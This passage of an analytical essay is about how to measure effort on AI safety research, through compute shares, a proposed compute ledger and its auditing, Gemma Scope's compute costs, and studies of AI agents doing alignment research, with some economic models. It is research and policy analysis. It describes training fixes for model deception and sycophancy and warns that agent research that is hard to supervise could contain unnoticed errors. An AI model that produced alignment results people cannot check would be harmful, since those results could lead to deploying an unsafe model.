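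A single week is also a short sample. Suppose a company's safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week and its other researchers use 94, including 50 to train a large new model. When the training run ends and the company moves those 50 units to serving customers, the safety share doubles from 6% to 12%, although the safety researchers are doing the same work as before. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which should make such jumps easier to recognise. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

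Despite these problems, the disclosure helps fill the largest gap in the dollar estimates, which is companies' own spending on safety. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. If half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be $1.2 billion a year, or about two-thirds of what Manifund expects its 13 philanthropic funders to give in 2026. If a quarter did, the amount would be $600 million, which is still more than those funders gave in 2025. Both amounts depend on the assumed research share and on the week in July being typical.

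### Where "6 to 12%" came from

Ghaffary gave a higher figure in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writing that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. This makes the safety share sound like a range with a midpoint of 9%.

The 12% appears to be the share of research compute directed by AI agents that went to safety projects. Soni, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Infobae all describe it that way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research of all kinds made up 12% of total research compute.

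The first account is probably right. Reuters reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it had counted evenly mixed work as capability. That reason makes sense if the figures measure safety's share, but it would be irrelevant if they measured how much research AI carries out.

If so, 6% is the figure for all AI research and development, and the 12% is already part of it. Let *a* be the fraction of research compute that AI agents direct, and *s* the safety share of the rest:

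0.12 × *a* + *s* × (1 − *a*) = 0.06

If agents direct a quarter of the compute, safety must get 4% of the remainder for the overall average to be 6%. If they direct half, safety must get none of the remainder, so agents can't direct more than half.

A higher safety share for AI-driven research doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's agents are more inclined to work on safety or that its managers steer them towards it. Large training runs use a lot of compute, and if Anthropic classes most of them as human-directed, they lower the safety share of that category.

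Bloomberg's wording also changes the denominator from research compute to all computing resources. If research takes half of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute is 3% of the total. The word "monitoring" also suggests checking models while people use them, which is different from studying how to align them.

### A ledger of every job

Anthropic classified its own compute for one week. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a permanent ledger that an outside auditor could check. They mainly want to verify a slowdown of AI development, so their priority is measuring how much compute goes into making models more capable. The ledger would also measure safety research as a by-product.

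Under their proposal, a company logs the chip-hours, chip type, time and owner of every job that runs on its chips. For a job that serves a customer, it also logs which model ran and whether it will use the results for training. For a research job, it logs the code, the datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job launches. An agent on a small safety project might start a large training run, and without these links an auditor would see only two unrelated jobs.

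The company then adds up the hours and uses AI and human judgement to separate capability work from everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. That is stricter than Anthropic's rule for the July figure. A project that mainly helps safety but also makes models somewhat better at coding would presumably count as safety for Anthropic and as capability for Dean and Larsen.

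They give an invented disclosure to show what the result might look like:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |

The last row is the closest to safety research, but it leaves out safety research that also helps capabilities, and it might include studies that concern neither, such as research on how people use a product. Dean and Larsen admit that the category is hard to define crisply, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute on the other side of it. That works for verifying a slowdown, but the line matters a lot for measuring safety effort, because the category is only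 4% of the total and reclassifying a few large projects could double it.

The ledger also wouldn't show how much compute goes to interpretability or scalable oversight unless the company added a column for the purpose of each job. Since the log already includes the owner and the code, that column would probably be easy to add, though auditors would have one more label to check.

### How wrong the ledger could be

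The company would publish its totals regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to advance would have strong reasons to find loopholes. They claim that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even in that situation.

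If they mean six percentage points of total compute, the audit is accurate enough for their purpose. In their examples, capabilities work takes 66% of compute without a slowdown, counting the customer data used for training, and 20% with one. An auditor who was off by six points could still easily tell the two apart. But six points is more than the 4% for non-capabilities research, so the same auditor couldn't tell whether a company had doubled its safety research or abandoned it. If they mean 6% of each category, the error is much less serious, since the 4% would then lie between 3.8% and 4.2%.

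The most obvious risk is that a company could relabel capability work as safety work, or have an outside firm do it so that it never appears in the log. An earlier forum post, *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, concedes that a daily disclosure rule would tempt companies to disguise their spending, and relies on severe penalties for executives to deter fraud. Dean and Larsen also want companies to report through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and moving later to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

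Penalties work less well when nobody is lying. If managers know that the board wants a higher safety share, each of them may classify doubtful cases as safety. Suppose that 10% of a company's research could reasonably go in either category. The company could honestly report a safety share of 6% one year and 11% the next because its managers had classified half of that research differently.

To make mislabelling harder, Dean and Larsen would have each report describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, say 30, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that category went to mislabelled projects, a sample of 30 draws would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for one report and 97% over six. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description, which may be the harder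 part.

### Converting chips into one unit

Newer chips do more per hour than older ones, so Dean and Larsen propose converting all chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. One hour on a chip three times as fast as an H100 would count as three H100-hours.

The trouble is that a chip doesn't have a single speed. Compared with an H100, a new chip might be 2.5 times as fast at training a large model and 4 times as fast at generating text. Suppose that a safety team uses 10,000 hours on H100s, and the capability teams use 90,000 hours on the new chip:

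| Weight of one hour on the new chip | Safety team's share |
|---|---|
| 1 (no conversion) | 10% |
| 2.5 (speed in training) | 4.3% |
| 3.4 (ratio of rental prices) | 3.2% |
| 4 (speed in generating text) | 2.7% |

The rental ratio compares Sarı's median prices for the newest chips and for the 2020–2023 generation. The best weight depends on what the capability teams do. A weight of 2.5 is fair if they spend all their time training models, but 4 is better if they mostly have models generate answers to learn from.

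The choice matters only when teams use different mixes of chips. If the safety team had the same mix of old and new chips as everyone else, it would have 10% in every row. Safety researchers who inherit old chips after the training teams move to newer ones would look much better supplied in a count of hours than in a count of H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, so readers could see whether a change in the ratios explained a change in the shares. Readers would also need the hours for each type of chip in each category to redo the calculation with other ratios.

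A compute count also needs a rule for idle chips. The ledger puts them in their own category, which includes spares, chips that are down and new racks not yet in use. If a safety team reserves 100 chips and keeps 60 busy, it uses 60, but a company that had promised to "allocate" compute to safety could claim all 100.

### What a checkable promise would specify

Dean and Larsen's invented company can truthfully report several different safety shares for the same two weeks:

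| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of compute in use | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities research and misuse classifiers | 8.0% | 8.6% | 11.1% |

The last figure counts the classifiers as research in both the numerator and the denominator. From the same log, a company that wanted to impress the public could choose 11.1%, and a critic could choose 4.0%. The 5.9% figure is the closest to Anthropic's measure, although the definitions differ and the example is made up.

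The period over which the share is measured can matter as much as the other two choices. Suppose a company uses no compute for safety research in the first nine months of a year and 20% of its compute in the last three. If its total compute stayed constant, it would meet a 5% annual target but miss a 5% quarterly target in three of the four quarters. It could also report 20% by choosing a week from the last quarter. If its compute was growing, the last quarter would make up more of the year's total, so the annual share would exceed 5%.

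OpenAI could have avoided most of the later dispute with a more specific pledge, such as "In every quarter until July 2027, projects whose main purpose is to align superintelligent systems will use at least 20% of the H100-equivalent hours that we use for research." That would have been a much larger commitment than 5% a year of the 2023 stock. OpenAI could have made a smaller commitment by promising a fixed number of H100-equivalent hours per quarter. The team would have received the same amount however much OpenAI's total compute grew, and could have planned around it.

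Fixed amounts are also better for measuring effort, because a constant share hides any growth in total compute. A share is more useful for judging priorities, since it shows how a company divides its compute. Publishing both would reveal total compute, which companies may consider a commercial secret.

### Proposals for minimum shares

A required share of compute for safety is harder to write into law when the definition of safety is vague. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, tries to get around this problem. It suggests that the US government require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. Gan asks which of the other two uses should give up the compute.

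Transparency here means that a company publishes the results of everything it runs on the safety compute and, by default, the code. AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to separate safety from capability research, because most projects will probably mix the two and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. If publication were mandatory, a company that did capability research on this compute would bear the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

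A company required to publish its safety research might keep its best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that most need it. AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more. It also considers an alternative with less publication, in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights the research produced.

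Because the details are untested, AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It recommends pilots at 5 to 20%. When it models the full 25%, it assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of total compute spent directly on capability research. This is equivalent to a fifth of the safety compute going to capabilities, even with every result published.

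These percentages are shares of a company's total compute, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research compute, so they aren't directly comparable. If research takes half of Anthropic's compute, its safety work uses about 3% of the total. Reaching the 5% starting level would then require an increase of about two-thirds, and reaching the 25% minimum would require roughly eight times as much compute as safety work uses now. The difference could be larger, because Anthropic doesn't publish everything it counts as safety work.

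Another option is to limit research compute as a whole. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for internal research and development, as the first of several layers of restrictions. An auditor would then have to separate research from serving customers, which is easier than separating safety from capability research. But a cap alone doesn't protect safety research. A company that had to halve its research compute might cut safety and capability research equally, which would halve the compute for safety but leave its share unchanged, or it might cut safety first.

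A minimum share carries the opposite risk, that a company will use compute for safety just to meet the requirement. If Anthropic had to increase its safety compute eightfold within a few months, it couldn't hire and train eight times as many safety researchers. It could run the same experiments on larger models, repeat them more often, or give more of the work to AI agents. Some of this would be valuable, especially for a team that was short of chips, as the Superalignment team was, but the rest would mainly fill the quota.

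## How much compute a researcher needs: Gemma interpretability, mathematical theory and automated researchers

Giving a safety team more chips helps only if its researchers have experiments to run on them. The amount of compute one person can use varies enormously between research agendas, which a company-wide percentage doesn't show. Some interpretability projects train thousands of small networks, while a mathematician may need only a laptop. In 2026, Anthropic also ran alignment experiments that used compute to run AI agents that did the research themselves.

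### Gemma Scope's 2,000 sparse autoencoders

In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying its open Gemma 2 models. The tools are sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that try to split a model's internal activity into separate concepts. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the original list, x, into a much longer one, f(x), in which almost every entry is zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the few entries that aren't. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

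squared error in rebuilding x + λ × number of non-zero entries in f(x)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the balance between them. If training works, each entry responds to something a person can recognise. For example, Google DeepMind describes an entry, from a later version, that responds to phrases about online scams.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) took a lot of compute because it involved training so many autoencoders. The project covered three locations in every layer of two models, one with 26 layers and one with 42, for a total of 204 locations. It trained at least two sizes of autoencoder for each location and released several versions with different levels of sparsity, which brought the total to over 2,000 autoencoders. This used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's large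 model from 2020, and about 20 pebibytes of model activations were saved to disk. Google DeepMind's announcement (2024) instead puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. The two percentages compare the same project to different models, so readers need to know how much compute each model took to make sense of them.

A figure per researcher is more useful, and the paper contains enough detail for a rough one. Training an autoencoder with 131,000 entries on eight TPUv3s, an older Google chip, takes 45 milliseconds per 4,096 examples. Training on 8 billion examples therefore takes about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. If all 2,000 autoencoders took that long, the total would be 390,000 chip-hours. The true figure is probably lower because most of them are narrower, though a few are eight times as wide.

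An H100 has about eight times the peak speed of a TPUv3, so by that measure the total is just under 50,000 H100-hours, or about 5,000 for each of the paper's ten authors. Each author's share equals one H100 running for a little more than half a year. The invented agenda B has 400 chips for five people, or 80 per researcher.

At rental prices of $1.60 to $5.45 per chip-hour, 50,000 hours would cost $80,000 to $270,000 today. Whether that makes a project "compute-heavy" depends partly on who pays for it. A company that pays its researchers $425,000 a year would spend less than one salary, while a university could pay two to five PhD students for a year with the same money.

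The estimate leaves out any experiments that preceded the final training runs. It also leaves out storage, because it counts only chip-hours. The saved activations for a single location in the 9B model take about 100 tebibytes, far more than most university groups could keep on their own disks.

### One team's compute as other people's equipment

Lieberum and colleagues released the autoencoders because the cost of training them had limited research outside industry. A student who wants to know how Gemma 2 represents deception can now download one instead of training it, which would take eight chips for a day and 100 tebibytes of disk space. Running the model on test questions may take only a few chip-hours.

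According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor suite covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first. It also includes tools that follow a computation across several layers at once. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) notes that these tools need more compute and memory because the amount of data in each training step grows with the number of layers. Outsiders can explore the results in a browser through Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demo, without downloading anything.

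In a compute count, all of this goes to Google DeepMind and almost none to the people who use it. Suppose that 40 outside researchers each use 500 chip-hours of their own in a year and all depend on a suite that took 50,000 chip-hours to train. Spreading the suite's compute over the 40 adds 1,250 each, so their work requires 3.5 times as much compute as they record. We should count the suite only once in the agenda's total, under the organization that trained it. But a funder who wants to start a similar agenda without existing tools should budget for 1,750 chip-hours per researcher.

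The compute count would include the same 50,000 chip-hours even if nobody had downloaded the suite. Reuse is some evidence of value, but it is hard to measure from citations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for instance, introduces Gemma Scope 2 in its background section, and a citation count would treat that like any passing mention. Google DeepMind's team had by then deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders, but still hoped others would find the suite useful.

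Released tools also become obsolete. An autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 doesn't fit Gemma 3, so the team had to train a new suite less than 17 months after the first. If 40 people use a suite for two years and then move to a newer model, its compute should count as about 625 chip-hours per person per year, much as an accountant would spread the cost of a laboratory instrument.

### Theory and the missing denominator

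The learning-theoretic agenda, by contrast, has about three researchers, who need a lot of time to prove theorems but hardly any compute. A fourth researcher would increase the agenda's labour by a third and leave its compute close to zero.

A funder who judged neglect by how little compute an agenda uses would always pick this agenda, and might then offer its researchers 10,000 chip-hours they couldn't use. Hours of skilled labour are the only input worth counting for work like this.

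If the same three theorists began to run AI agents that search for proofs, their compute could rise from almost nothing to thousands of chip-hours a year while they worked on the same questions. To tell whether the research effort had grown, we would need to know how much of the proving the agents did.

### Ten alignment failures at $4 an hour

Anthropic has tested this kind of substitution on problems with a measurable answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained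 a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, posted the score where the other four could see it, and repeated this cycle.

The agents tried 1,601 methods, and the best ones significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to larger models.

If all ten runs lasted the full 48 hours, they would total 2,400 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs roughly $4 per hour, so the runs would cost at most about $9,600. Training each method for half an hour adds about 800 chip-hours, and testing the trained models took more. Two further experiments on larger models, each using 12 agents for a week, would add about 4,000 agent-hours.

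An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), seems to have been more expensive. Its agents worked on scalable oversight. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that 800 hours of research cost $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The two rates may not cover the same costs, since the April figure could include model training.

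The three kinds of work now fit on one scale, with authors standing in for researchers where nobody has published working hours:

| | People | Chip-hours | Chip-hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 10 authors | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | about 3 FTEs | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Automated researchers | 3 authors | about 800 for training | about 270, plus up to 800 agent-hours |

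The automated study needed few chips for training because its models were small and each test was short. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when a model works on a task for days. If testing one method took eight chips for 48 hours, testing 150 methods for a single failure would take 57,600 chip-hours, more than all of Gemma Scope used.

### Why the human comparison is unfair

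Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. These people had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

But the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test it, so Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is.

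The scoring rule makes the lack of testing an even greater disadvantage. It takes the geometric mean of the improvements on all the benchmarks, so an idea that closes half the gap on three benchmarks and does nothing on a fourth scores zero. An agent would see the zero within hours and change its method, but the person never found out. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities.

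The deception example also suggests that testing mattered more than ideas. The best human proposal and the best agent method both relied on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it, and they differed mainly in the refinements.

The agents and humans look much closer when compared by hours instead of scores. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but five were working at once, so this took about 32 agent-hours. The 28 people submitted 30 ideas, or about four per failure. At up to eight hours each, that is at most 34 human hours per failure. On this evidence, an agent-hour was worth about one human hour, but a major caveat is that only the agents could run experiments.

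The study does give some reason to think human ideas add little on such tasks. The agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. People still had to choose the benchmarks and check them, reading roughly 25 test examples and 25 model responses for each candidate.

The winning methods may also weaken instruction following, which the headline scores don't show. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check because the test was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. A company would want to investigate this before using any of them.

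### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the same Claude model on questions without a fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on controlling a model's personality traits and one on detecting when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results.

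The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in three times: to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was the agents' judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers repeatedly said the drafts weren't good enough, the agents mostly just added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

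Two papers are limited evidence, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures. The team plans to test newer models, which may well do better.

The value of an agent-hour depends on more than the model, since Claude Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other. The Anthropic agents could check every idea against a score within hours, while the other agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

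### What an agent-hour is worth

We can convert agent-hours into human hours with a simple formula:

value of one agent-hour = human hours the same work would take × usable share − human hours spent supervising

For a measurable failure, 32 agent-hours roughly matched 34 human hours, which suggests a starting value of one human hour per agent-hour. People who could test their ideas would surely have done better, so suppose that only half of that hour is usable. Suppose also that someone spends 24 hours checking benchmarks and reading the best methods for each 240-hour run, or 0.1 hours of supervision per agent-hour.

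Suppose a fifth of the agents' work on an open question is usable, mainly the literature review and the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues say an expert needs days to review agent work in depth. If reviewing 144 hours of it takes just under three working days, supervision comes to 0.15 hours per agent-hour.

| | Measurable failure | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours for the same work | 1 | 1 |
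| Usable share | 50% | 20% |
| Supervision | 0.10 hours | 0.15 hours |
| Value of one agent-hour | 0.40 human hours | 0.05 human hours |
| Cost of running the agent for an hour | about $4 | about $8 |
| Cost per human hour gained | $10 | $160 |

The $8 is based on what the agents in the second study spent. It leaves out the cost of chips for experiments, but the difference is so large that including them would hardly matter. On the measurable task, an agent's research labour costs a small fraction of the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human participants, but on the open question it costs slightly more than theirs did.

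The second result is also fragile, because one more day of checking per paper would reduce the value of the agent's work to zero. That value could be negative if mistakes get through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment includes many tasks that people find hard to supervise, so research on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A team that trusted a flawed result might deploy a dangerous model, which would be far worse than having done no research. Spending less time on supervision would raise the value of an agent-hour in the formula while making this outcome more likely.

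Agent-hours also don't add up as simply as the formula implies. In the Anthropic study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, and 95% of those for power-seeking belonged to one family. The agents needed about 32 hours of combined work to pass the best human idea, then spent up to 208 more refining their methods. Those later hours were probably worth less than the first 32. Sharing results seems to help, though the evidence is a single run on sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents from reading each other's results, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%.

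### Five people who count as 25

These values can make a headcount badly misleading. Suppose two agendas each employ five people who work 2,000 hours a year, and all of them stop doing their own research to supervise agents. One agenda works on measurable failures and the other on open questions.

- On the measurable agenda, 10,000 hours of supervision are enough for 100,000 agent-hours. Half of that work is usable, which makes 50,000 human hours, or 25 FTEs.
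- On the open-ended agenda, the same supervision covers about 67,000 agent-hours. A fifth of that work is usable, which makes 13,300 human hours, or 6.7 FTEs.

Both agendas still have five people, as they did before they had any agents, so a headcount would show no growth in either. Yet the first is now almost four times as large as the second. Agent-hours alone would understate this gap, because the first agenda uses only 1.5 times as many as the second.

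Running agents for the first agenda would cost about $400,000 a year, less than the salary of another senior researcher, and would add the equivalent of 20 people. Managers would therefore move money towards problems that have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. If agents mostly speed up the measurable part of alignment research, the rest could make up a shrinking share of the total effort even if it lost no researchers.

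Supervision is the limit in both cases. The five people on the measurable agenda can oversee about 11 agents running around the clock, and buying a twelfth would add nothing unless someone checked its work. The shortage of supervisors resembles the shortage of mentors for junior researchers, except that agents can be added immediately, while it takes years to train someone to supervise them.

Counting outputs fails even more obviously. Each of the 1,601 methods in the Anthropic study came with its own short paper, so the three authors produced either one paper or 1,602, depending on whether the short papers are included.

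A survey of research effort should therefore record people's hours and agents' hours separately, along with the model used and the time people spent checking its work. Converting agent-hours to FTEs and adding them to the total would be risky, because the conversion rate differs eightfold between the two examples and will change with each new model. It could also count the same effort twice, since the compute total already includes the chips that run the agents.

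## Which unit predicts returns: evidence from dismissed scientists, bombed laboratories and AI companies

A funder could record people's hours, agents' hours, chip-hours and dollars for every agenda and still not know which measure should guide the next grant. The answer depends on how research turns effort into progress. Economists have studied this at universities, in the chip industry and recently at AI companies, though not all of their findings apply to alignment.

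### Why the choice of unit matters

People who favour neglected agendas usually assume that returns diminish. In a simple version of this assumption, every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000:

progress = *k* × ln(effort so far)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *k* stands for how promising the agenda is. The slope of the curve is the marginal return:

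marginal return = *k* ÷ effort so far

Suppose that the invented agendas A and B are both a year old and equally promising. A has 20 junior researchers and B has 5 senior ones. This is what one more unit of effort would add to each, depending on how we count:

| Unit | A's effort | B's effort | One more unit in A | One more unit in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 | 5 | 0.05*k* | 0.20*k* |
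| Researchers, each counted double | 40 | 10 | 0.025*k* | 0.10*k* |
| Juniors, with a senior counted as five | 20 | 25 | 0.05*k* | 0.04*k* |

Counting everyone double doesn't change the ranking, because B still leads by four to one. A quality factor cancels out if it is the same for all agendas, even if nobody knows its size, but it can reverse the ranking if it differs between them. This happens in the last row, where a junior would add slightly more to A than to B.

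The reversal matters to a funder with one junior to place, but not to one choosing between another junior for A and another senior for B. The senior counts as five juniors, so the gain to B is 5 × 0.04*k* = 0.20*k*, the same as with a plain headcount. The factor of five cancels because it applies to both the newcomer and the existing colleagues. The funder would still have to compare costs. Per $1 million of pay, the gain is about 0.47*k* for B and 0.25*k* for A.

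The formula also requires the total effort an agenda has ever received, while most counts in this field cover a single year or date. If B's five people had worked for ten years, B would have received 50 researcher-years and A only 20. One more researcher-year would then add two and a half times as much to A as to B, although B has a quarter as many staff.

Returns might diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. If progress grew with the square root of effort, an agenda with a quarter of the effort would have twice the marginal return instead of four times. Two equally promising agendas would rank in the same order on either curve. But if A were three times as promising as B, B would still have the higher marginal return by headcount on the logarithmic curve, while A would have the higher one on the square-root curve.

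### When dollars are enough

Most agendas need both people and chips. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

*F* = [*γ* × *K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*F* is the effective research effort, *K* is compute and *L* is labour. The weight *γ* says how much the work relies on compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, says how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, chips and people are substitutes, and a team that is short of one can make do with more of the other. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements. At *σ* = 0, the team needs them in fixed proportions, and extra people without extra chips add nothing. (At *σ* = 1, the formula doesn't work as written, and economists use *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*) instead.)

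Suppose an agenda can buy as much of both as it likes at market prices. It will move money between people and chips until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research. Doubling the budget then doubles both inputs and doubles *F*, so *F* equals the budget divided by *c*, the cost of one unit of research effort. Putting this into the logarithmic curve gives:

progress = *k* × ln(budget ÷ *c*) = *k* × ln(budget) − *k* × ln(*c*)

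The last term doesn't depend on the budget, so one more dollar adds *k* ÷ budget. An agenda that spends mostly on mathematicians will have a different value of *c* from one that spends mostly on chips, but *c* drops out, so the funder needs to know only how much each agenda has spent so far, in today's prices.

This is the best argument for counting dollars, but it fails when researchers can't buy one of the inputs their agenda needs. That was probably true of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which struggled to get chips.

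To see how much that matters, take *γ* = ½ and *σ* = ½, which simplifies the formula to *F* = 2*KL* ÷ (*K* + *L*). Suppose one unit of compute costs the same as one researcher. A rationed team has 20 researchers but only 5 units of compute, because its employer won't provide more. A balanced team has 12.5 of each. Both teams cost the same, but the rationed team's effective effort is 8, compared with 12.5 for the balanced team.

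Another researcher raises the rationed team's effort by 1%, and another unit of compute raises it by 15%. Either would raise the balanced team's effort by 4%. A funder who looked only at dollars would treat the two teams as identical. A funder who compared their compute would expect another unit to help the rationed team 2.5 times as much as the balanced team. The true ratio is about four, but this funder would still be right to send the chips to the rationed team.

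How badly dollars mislead depends on *σ*. The rationed team has four times as many researchers as units of compute, so one more unit of compute adds 4^(1/*σ*) times as much as one more researcher:

| Elasticity of substitution | Value of a unit of compute, in researchers of the same cost |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.1 | about 1 million |

Total spending remains a fair guide to returns if chips and people can easily replace each other, because a shortage of one then does little harm. Otherwise, the funder has to find out which one is scarce.

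### Lost scientists and lost laboratories

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities on university research. The Nazi government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, and Allied bombs later destroyed research facilities at German and Austrian universities. Neither kind of loss depended much on how well a department's research was going, so Waldinger could compare departments that lost a lot with departments that lost little, with little risk of mistaking an existing decline for an effect of the loss.

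Losing 10% of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The loss of leading scientists did the most damage.

The difference in how long the losses lasted is more informative than the four-to-one ratio, which isn't an exchange rate between people and equipment because a tenth of the scientists and a tenth of the buildings don't cost the same. A university could rebuild a laboratory, but it couldn't easily replace the scientists it had lost. Spending figures would have shown the new laboratory as a full recovery of the physical loss, which was about right, but they wouldn't have shown the lasting damage from the dismissals.

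Scientists depend on expensive equipment much more than they did in the 1930s, so facilities may matter more today. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about 100 fires, floods, crimes and other mishaps at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched each of 244 heads of damaged laboratories with a similar scientist elsewhere. After the event, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers than their matches, or 18% fewer when papers were weighted by impact. Their output showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later.

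This seems to contradict Waldinger, but the type of equipment explains much of the difference. Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, published less for at most two years. The lasting decline came from the loss of specialised equipment and materials that scientists had developed themselves. In 2002, for example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz did about $4 million of damage to two laboratories, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Another difference is that Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individual scientists, while Waldinger followed departments, which can recover by hiring someone else.

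Scientists in older laboratories who lost specialised equipment tended to change topics and recover. Those in very old laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive. The type of loss and the laboratory's age weren't random, so other differences between the scientists may explain part of these patterns.

Rented chips are generic equipment, so a safety team whose cloud contract ends can usually rent similar ones elsewhere if it can pay. It would probably struggle much more to replace a dataset its members had spent years checking, or software only they understood. Chip-hours and dollars measure what the team buys, but its most valuable equipment may be mainly the product of its own past work. This is another reason to look at cumulative research hours as well as the latest budget.

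Both studies measure losses, and gains of the same size may have different effects. A dismissed scientist leaves behind collaborators and half-finished projects, while a new recruit has to find collaborators and start projects. The effect of losing 10% of a department therefore probably overstates what 10% more people would add in their first few years.

### Opposite answers from four AI companies

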